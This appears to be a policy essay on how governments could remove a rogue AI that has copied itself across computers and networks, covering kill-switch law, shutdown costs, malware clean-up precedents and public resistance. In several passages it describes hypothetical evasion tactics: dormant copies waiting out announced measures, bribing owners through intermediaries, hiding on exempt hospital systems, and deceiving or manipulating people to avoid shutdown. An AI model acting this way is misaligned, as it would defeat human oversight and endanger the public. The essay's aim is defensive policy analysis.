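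*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the most extreme case, an AI that has spread across the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Two of the three options it examines are shutting down the global internet and exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude, so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a huge area. Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer considers the internet shutdown particularly difficult. The pulse would affect healthy computers as well as infected ones, and many owners would have to replace their equipment rather than restore it. All three options have an uncertain chance of success and a serious risk of collateral damage.

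The third option, specialised software, is gentler but would still intrude on bystanders. Vermeer proposes a "hunter/killer" AI that would search computers for the rogue one and destroy it, and "digital vermin", programs that would spread quickly and use up the computing capacity the rogue AI needs. Owners of healthy machines would have to tolerate slower computers or an uninvited program going through their files. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so owners might have two AI systems to worry about.

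He would shut down power and production across whole regions only as a last resort, when humanity is about to lose control permanently. He expects a shutdown to interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. These are his judgements, and he did not simulate a shutdown. But a long regional blackout would certainly endanger patients who depend on electrical equipment at home, and no later payment could make up for that harm.

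### When the measures can end

British farmers could show that their cattle were probably uninfected by waiting three weeks, but a dormant copy of an AI has no incubation period. In Gruetzemacher's example, the copy waits until officials lift their measures, so a month without signs of the AI while the network was down would be poor evidence that it had gone. If a copy had survived, officials would have to start over after lifting the measures.

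He thinks the one nearly certain way to eliminate a rogue AI is to leave the network disconnected until engineers have replaced the computers and equipment that might hold a copy. He thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already close to threatening human survival. Owners would permanently lose healthy machines, rather than just losing service temporarily.

Officials therefore have to compare the harm from the AI with the harm from stopping it. Gruetzemacher suggests that they should adopt a class of measures only when the AI's damage reaches roughly the damage those measures would do. The chance of failure matters too. If L is the harm that the AI would do if left alone, D the damage from the measure and p the chance that the measure works, acting is worthwhile when

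pL > D.

Suppose that closing a cloud region for five days costs its users $5 billion. If the closure is certain to stop the AI, it is worth doing when the AI would otherwise cause more than $5 billion of harm. If there is an even chance that copies survive elsewhere, that harm must exceed $10 billion. Comparing totals this way doesn't settle who should bear the cost, which Virginia's choice between cedars and apples also left open.

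Gruetzemacher proposes making D smaller. If governments prepared reserves of food, medicine and backup power, a shutdown would harm fewer people, and leaders would be more willing to order one in time. The reserves would help bystanders even if nobody ever lost control of an AI, because storms and ordinary cyberattacks also cut off power and networks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

American officials have no general law for this. The nearest thing is a bill, H.R. 9917, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. Lieu's published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, so the break-in did not inspire the bill.

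The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the system, shut it down and cut off users. The homeland security secretary could revise these definitions every year.

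The secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

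The last of these is very broad, although the order must be proportionate to the incident. A company that broke the law could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill gives customers little protection. The company must tell them about an order as far as practicable. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The bill gives customers no right of appeal and no payment.

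Only the company can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during the review. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A business that runs its order desk on the system could be without it for a week before the secretary replied, and if the company chose not to appeal, nobody would argue on the customers' behalf. An order could also cut off a single user whom the secretary had identified as a risk, and that user could not appeal under the bill. Customers might still claim compensation under the constitution, but a claim for losing access to a rented service would probably be weaker than one for losing a tree.

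The bill does not cover owners who have no connection with the company. It gives the secretary no power to wipe a home computer or close an unrelated firm's servers. This protects those owners, but it also means the secretary could not use the bill against copies that had already spread to their machines.

The bill might not have covered the July break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Although the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a good argument that the exclusion applied.

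In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom his party had just elected to its fourth-highest post in the House, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, when the Democrats would control the House.

### Who could turn off the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI fast enough. They consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, and exclude threats to civilisation, where leaders might quickly disregard legal obstacles. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting off the grid supply would be "at best a weak backstop".

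An order could fail if officials couldn't find the building, if its generators kept it running, or if it was unclear which agency had authority to act. A capable AI could also make the earlier, cheaper remedies fail, for example, by deceiving or threatening the people who would switch it off. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an AI that can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order.

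Court proceedings could help bystanders, because a judge might ask whether officials could disconnect one tenant and leave the rest alone. But the delay could also hurt bystanders if the AI spread to more machines during the case, because officials would then have to shut down or wipe more computers. Injunctions in Florida similarly gave citrus canker time to reach more trees.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) says it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act fits their complaint because it has the homeland security secretary decide but relies on the company to carry out the decision.

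For uninvolved owners, the most important of Frazier's questions is probably what the switch would turn off. An order that covers the whole building, rather than one tenant's machines, would stop every tenant's business.

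## Whether owners of healthy computers would resist

No government has yet asked people to give up healthy computers to stop an AI. Smaller episodes offer some evidence about how owners would respond, but on the most pessimistic view, a few refusals would be enough to save the AI even if most owners complied.

### A few refusals among billions of computers

*Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an essay on an internet forum, imagines governments trying to remove an AI by reinstalling the software on every computer in the world at an agreed hour. They put a leaflet through every door and cut the power to enforce the order. Everyone then restarts from a government disc that erases the AI. The essay predicts that even this would fail. Hospitals would keep running on their own power, gamers would restore saved games from infected memory sticks, and some people would think it was a conspiracy.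 The AI might also have paid someone, on a plausible pretext, to keep some data on CDs and install it later without knowing what it was.

By a rough calculation, such a clean-up could tolerate very little refusal. The essay cites an estimate of about 1.2 internet devices per person in 2012, or roughly 8.5 billion in all. If one device in a million held a complete copy of the AI, there would be 8,500 copies. To have an even chance of removing them all, crews could miss only about one device in 12,000. They might have to miss even fewer in practice, because the calculation assumes that the copies are scattered at random, whereas a capable AI, unlike a bacterium, could put them where it expected owners to refuse.

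The essay also suggests avoiding the problem by accepting that some copies will survive and keeping them short of computing power, which amounts to endemic management. That would mean guarding only the networks with enough storage, processing power and connections to be useful to an AI. The essay estimates that there were about a million of these, counting each office or campus as one. A copy on a gamer's memory stick would then matter little unless it could reach one of those networks. A reader commenting on the essay objected that an AI able to survive a worldwide clean-up would probably find its way back online. But preventing that would mainly be the job of the people who run large networks, so household refusals would do less harm than in a campaign that had to remove every copy.

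*Can't we just unplug it?*, another forum essay, describes what makes any system hard to switch off. Some obstacles are technical, such as speed, concealment and spare copies. People also come to depend on the system, and anyone who benefits from it has a reason to oppose its removal. The essay predicts that the earliest opposition will come as much from emotional attachment and concern for the AI's welfare as from economic dependence.

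Some owners might resist because they wanted their computers left alone, and others because they wanted to keep the AI. The second motive has no parallel in the farm cases. Florida homeowners were attached to their trees, but not to citrus canker.

### Removing malware without asking

American officials have already removed hostile software from private computers without asking the owners. In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange mail servers and left web shells, scripts that let them return. Many owners deleted the scripts, but hundreds remained at the end of March. According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI, with a court's permission, sent a command through each remaining web shell in one group that made the server delete it. SecurityWeek reports that agents did this without the owners' knowledge. The FBI then tried to tell the owners by e-mail, directly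 or through their internet providers.

In a larger operation that ended in January 2025, the Justice Department obtained nine warrants and deleted a program called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had used the program to control computers and steal information from them. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

Neither announcement mentions an owner who objected. This is weak evidence of consent, because the owners found out too late to refuse. But they also had little to complain about. The FBI had tested the PlugX command and found that it did not disturb the computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. The owners still had working computers and had lost only a program that most of them had never noticed, whereas Chris Tyson of Coral Gables came home to find 15 trees gone.

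However, all of these computers were infected. The commands worked only on machines where the malware was present, so agents did not have to clean all the computers around each infected one. A rogue AI would be unlikely to leave officials such a convenient channel. The two operations are therefore a good guide to how owners of infected machines might react to careful cleaning, but a poor guide to how people would react if officials wiped computers with no sign of infection.

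The gentle methods also left some of the danger in place. The FBI did not repair the flaws in the Exchange servers or look for other malware, so hackers could have returned to any server whose owner did nothing more. PlugX can spread on USB drives, and Sekoia, a French security company, worked out two ways to remove it. One made the program delete itself, and the other also cleaned any USB drive plugged in at the time. The international campaign mostly used the first because it was less intrusive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Even the second would have missed drives that were not plugged in, and SecurityWeek warned that PlugX might survive.

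Governments were a greater obstacle than owners. Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX*, a summary of a talk by the researchers, says that in September 2023 they took over the internet address that controlled PlugX. They could then have sent commands to infected machines, but The Record reports that they held back because they worried about the legal consequences of disinfecting other people's computers. They proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each state would decide for itself whether to disinfect machines. Of the more than 170 countries where infections had appeared, 34 asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in disinfection, and 10 carried it out.

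Some of the other countries may have had few infections or no suitable law, so they may not all have been holdouts. Still, the first American warrant came 11 months after Sekoia took control, even though the clean-up placed almost no burden on owners. An AI that copied itself across borders would benefit from a similar delay.

### BrickerBot

In 2016 and 2017 a hacker who called himself Janit0r disabled computers that other people's malware had infected or might infect. Criminals were using a program called Mirai to take over cheap devices, such as cameras and home routers, and direct floods of traffic at websites. Janit0r responded with BrickerBot, which broke into poorly protected devices and made them useless. American officials treated BrickerBot as an attack. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017) describes how the program used passwords built into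 the devices.

In *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), his farewell message, Janit0r says he disabled more than 10 million devices in 13 months. He also says he disabled a few hundred thousand modems at two Indian telephone companies in July 2017, while Loeb (2017) cites a report of over 60,000 internet outages there. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is some reason to be cautious about his larger claims, including the total.

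Many of the people who lost service had simply accepted the modem their provider sent them. In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost their internet and telephone connections. SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider* reports that the company needed nearly two weeks to repair all the modems. Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network but that other malware had also just infected the modems, so the cause remains uncertain. Frustrated customers quickly used up the stock of replacements, according to Loeb (2017).

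Owners could not refuse BrickerBot because they did not know it was coming or whom to blame. Their response is more useful as a warning about the aftermath of a mass shutdown. Even people who accept the order will want their machines back, and there may not be enough spare parts and technicians. If officials wiped 100 million computers and 50,000 technicians each restored 20 a day, the work would take 100 days. An owner who would tolerate losing her computer for a day might well resist losing it for three months.

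Janit0r thought the sacrifice was worthwhile. He cited a report by the internet company Akamai of 89 per cent fewer very large attacks in the first quarter of 2017 than a year earlier. Other defences were also improving, so he may be claiming too much credit. By his own account, a new strain of Mirai spread quickly in his last two months. He stopped because he had "made many enemies" and feared for his safety, and he warned that his work had helped only temporarily. As with bird flu, destroying hosts had not removed the source of new infections.

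### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The best evidence that people may defend an AI for its own sake is the protest over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. It had been the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

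Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are evidence of what the protesters felt but not of how common those feelings were. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English-speaking users, includes similar comments from both groups. One Japanese user of the old model wrote, "I cried all morning", and an English speaker complained about performance and wanted the earlier model as a choice.

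People seem to have objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the loss itself. Lai found demands about rights and fair treatment in 52 per cent of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The higher figure represents only 16 of 31 posts, and angry people may simply use both kinds of language. But the pattern fits the experience of Jack Haire, who wanted Florida's inspectors off his property more than he wanted a better price for his trees.

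On 29 January 2026, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted, in part because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o on 13 February.

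For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. Posting peaked around the final retirement, which the protest failed to prevent. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. Only 2 per cent of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

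As in the disputes over Phoenix and the ostriches, the two outcomes probably depended less on the size of the protest than on how easily OpenAI could give way. In August 2025 the company could please paying customers by restoring a menu option. By February only 0.1 per cent of users still used the model, and keeping it would have meant maintaining an old product. That figure understates users' attachment, however, because OpenAI had already moved everyone to another model by default, and it still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

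The protesters could not be holdouts, because OpenAI controlled the only copies they could use. Developers could still use GPT-4o through a separate paid service, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, though Wu reports that the company withdrew the most recent version there four days later. If the protesters had been able to keep the model on their own computers, some would surely have done so, and OpenAI could not have removed those copies by announcing a retirement. Many AI models can already be downloaded. If one of them went rogue and officials ordered everyone to delete it, its admirers would hold thousands of harmless copies that looked exactly like the dangerous ones.

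Most of the users who protested to keep GPT-4o might well give it up if it had killed people. They were objecting to a commercial decision, and nobody had told them that keeping the model would endanger their neighbours.

### Sympathy for data centres

A household with a confiscated laptop would probably attract more sympathy than a company with a closed data centre. Some local politicians have already rejected data centres. In 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted against a large data-centre project. A government that closed a data centre during an emergency might therefore meet little public opposition at first.

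But that vote was about a proposed development, and people can oppose a building near their homes while relying every day on services that run in a similar building elsewhere. They would notice a closure when their bank or employer went offline. The owner's unpopularity would then matter less than the number of its customers, many of them small businesses with no part in the incident.

### How computers differ from trees and herds

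Owners have less reason to resist if they can get their property back, as they can when a computer has a good backup. In the rule for an owner's choice, her loss V is then the inconvenience of a lost day, perhaps $150, which a modest payment can cover. This no longer holds if officials also have to destroy the backup, or if someone's life depends on the machine while they wipe it.

Rapid spread could make each refusal far more harmful, but it would also leave less time for resistance to organise. If the number of copies doubled every two hours, a court order that delayed officials for one day would allow it to grow by a factor of 2¹², or about 4,000. An eight-month injunction in Florida, by contrast, might only have doubled the number of diseased trees. But a campaign that was over in a day would leave little time for protest camps, petitions or publicity about individual calves. Like the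 British crews who killed neighbouring herds within 48 hours, officials would benefit from moving quickly but would risk making mistakes that nobody could correct in time.

Hidden backups would make resistance more likely in the long run, because officials might have to return to the same owners with new requests, as they do with bird flu. Owners who gave up their machines once might do so again, but a third request would be harder to justify. The comparison is imperfect because wild ducks carry the virus without human help, while a copy on a disconnected disk is harmless until somebody plugs it in. Officials could therefore at least ask people to check their old disks.

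A threat to human life should make owners more cooperative. In the campaigns against citrus canker and foot-and-mouth, officials asked people to make sacrifices mainly to protect trade and farm incomes. Stopping an AI that endangered life would benefit almost everyone, including a householder with one laptop. She might still decide her own machine was harmless and leave the sacrifice to others. She would also have to believe the warning. Hundreds of supporters came to Edgewood to defend the ostriches even though the Canadian agency had cited the danger of H5N1 to people.

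The greatest difference is that an AI could take part in the dispute. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to use persuasion or deception to avoid removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive ChatGPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the AI planning it. Users may defend an AI simply because it has been kind to them, and there is no sign that GPT-4o organised the campaign on its behalf. A rogue AI could go further and send each owner a different argument, depending on whether they seemed lonely, suspicious or greedy.

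The AI could also pay owners. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that officials want to wipe seven million home computers and the AI needs only 300 pieces of itself to survive. Paying every owner $200 would cost the state $1.4 billion, while the AI could offer 300 owners $10,000 each for $3 million. The state would spend more than 450 times as much in total but offer each of those owners only one-fiftieth as much. Some of them would report the AI's offer, especially if they understood who was making it, but the AI could use an intermediary who told them they were storing something harmless.

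Of these differences, only the chance to restore a computer clearly reduces resistance, and even that depends on the method. A threat to life probably reduces it too, if people trust whoever announces the threat. The AI's ability to recruit allies makes resistance more dangerous than in any of the farm cases, so officials would have good reason to win over as many owners as possible before an incident began.

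### Cleaning before destroying

The malware operations and the culls both suggest that officials should return a working computer whenever they can. They could disconnect suspect machines first, copy the owner's files for checking, and wipe only what they cannot clear. A disconnected computer cannot infect another over the internet while its owner appeals. Farms have no good equivalent to disconnection, because a healthy tree near an infected one stays exposed to windborne disease during an appeal.

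People can care how a pest is eradicated even when nearly everybody wants it gone. *Python Hunting*, by Stone and Stone, compares abandoned AI-controlled machines, such as delivery robots, with the Burmese pythons that pet owners released in Florida's Everglades. The state encourages people to kill the snakes and pays hunters, but it requires humane methods because the public insists on them. Computer owners would probably also care how officials treat the family photographs on their machines.

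Gentle cleaning may fail. The milder PlugX command did not clean infected USB drives, and an AI would hide far better than PlugX did. An owner might also plug the machine back in. When the danger is great enough, destroying a disk may be safer than trusting a scan, but officials could then destroy only the disk and replace it the same day.

### Fixing the payment in advance

Vietnamese farmers doubted that compensation would arrive in time, and Florida paid some homeowners more than a decade late. A government could avoid both problems by setting the payments and setting aside the money before any incident. Households might receive a flat sum for each day without a computer, and businesses might receive a quick advance and have their full losses assessed later. The scheme would have to name the fund and the payment deadline, because owners have learned to distrust promises that depend on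 a later vote.

A flat sum would satisfy only owners with ordinary losses. When Britain offered farmers fixed rates, 96 per cent preferred a valuation, and a photographer who lost her archive would too. Generous compensation could also make owners careless about security, because the state would cover their losses. Officials could reduce that problem by paying for lost time but not for files that a routine backup would have saved, although this would be hardest on the people who lost most.

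Rewards for finding hidden copies might work better than compensation in some cases, and could compete with an AI's bribes. But while a hunter can hand in a dead python only once, a dishonest person could copy an AI's files onto ten old laptops and claim ten rewards, spreading the AI that officials were trying to remove.

### Reviewing quickly

British owners won most of their disputes over the contiguous cull because a local vet could consider the particular farm. A similar reviewer could exempt a hospital, or the other tenants of a data centre, without waiting for a court. The reviewer should be able to decide within hours and award payment for mistakes afterwards. To be safe, the machine would have to stay disconnected during the review. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a similar rule for OpenAI's own agents, under which staff must pause a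 suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Some owners could not wait even a few hours. A hospital that lost its records during an operation would be harmed before anyone read its appeal, so officials would need a list of such sites in advance. An AI that learned of the list would have a good reason to hide on those computers. Officials would probably have to spare the sites anyway and watch them closely, which would be expensive but better than switching off a ventilator.

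Fast review also leaves less time to hear the owner. The courts took ten months to decide the Canadian farm's case, and the farm's supporters still thought the agency had refused to look at the evidence. An emergency reviewer who took ten minutes would make more errors than a court. The Kill Switch bill avoids some of this work by letting only the company appeal, which leaves customers without a hearing.

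### Saying when the measures will end

People who would resist an open-ended shutdown may accept one that lasts three days. Florida kept felling trees for a decade, and by the end even its growers had lost confidence that the programme would finish. Officials should therefore announce when the order will lapse unless someone more senior renews it, and what they would need to find before asking for a renewal. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while technicians check them. Owners could then recover their files and basic services before officials were certain that the AI was gone.

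A fixed date may end the campaign too soon. An AI could read the rule too, and a dormant copy could wait for the announced date to pass. Officials could publish the limits on what owners must endure and keep their detection tests secret, but secrecy would raise the same suspicion the Canadian agency faced when it refused to test the ostriches. Giving an outside body access to the tests might satisfy some owners, but it would not satisfy those who think the emergency is a conspiracy.

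### Dealing with cloud companies first

Homeowners brought most of Florida's lawsuits, but federal funding ended soon after the growers changed sides. In Britain, farmers' unions and food companies helped to block vaccination. A government fighting an AI should therefore focus early on the owners with the most hosts and influence, including cloud companies. One agreement with a large provider could cover more useful computing power than millions of agreements with households. In the holdout formula, a provider that refused would count as a whole district of holdouts with fast connections to everyone else.

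The companies might cooperate more readily than the growers did. They can often move customers to other machines, they employ people who know how to isolate a server, and an AI loose on their networks would threaten their business. But they would lose fees for every hour of a shutdown and could face claims from customers. Their willingness might fade if the first shutdowns failed, as the growers' did when canker kept appearing after they had burned millions of trees. Contracts signed beforehand could settle who may order a shutdown, which customers lose service and who pays them.

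If officials negotiated with such companies first, the companies might shape the plan to suit themselves. They could ask officials to wipe home computers before closing a profitable data centre, just as a wider felling circle in Florida would have saved commercial trees at the expense of garden ones. Householders would have no part in the negotiations, and they would have little reason to cooperate with a plan that spared the machines most useful to the AI. Some providers would also be in countries that refused to take part, so the contracts and payments would not cover them.
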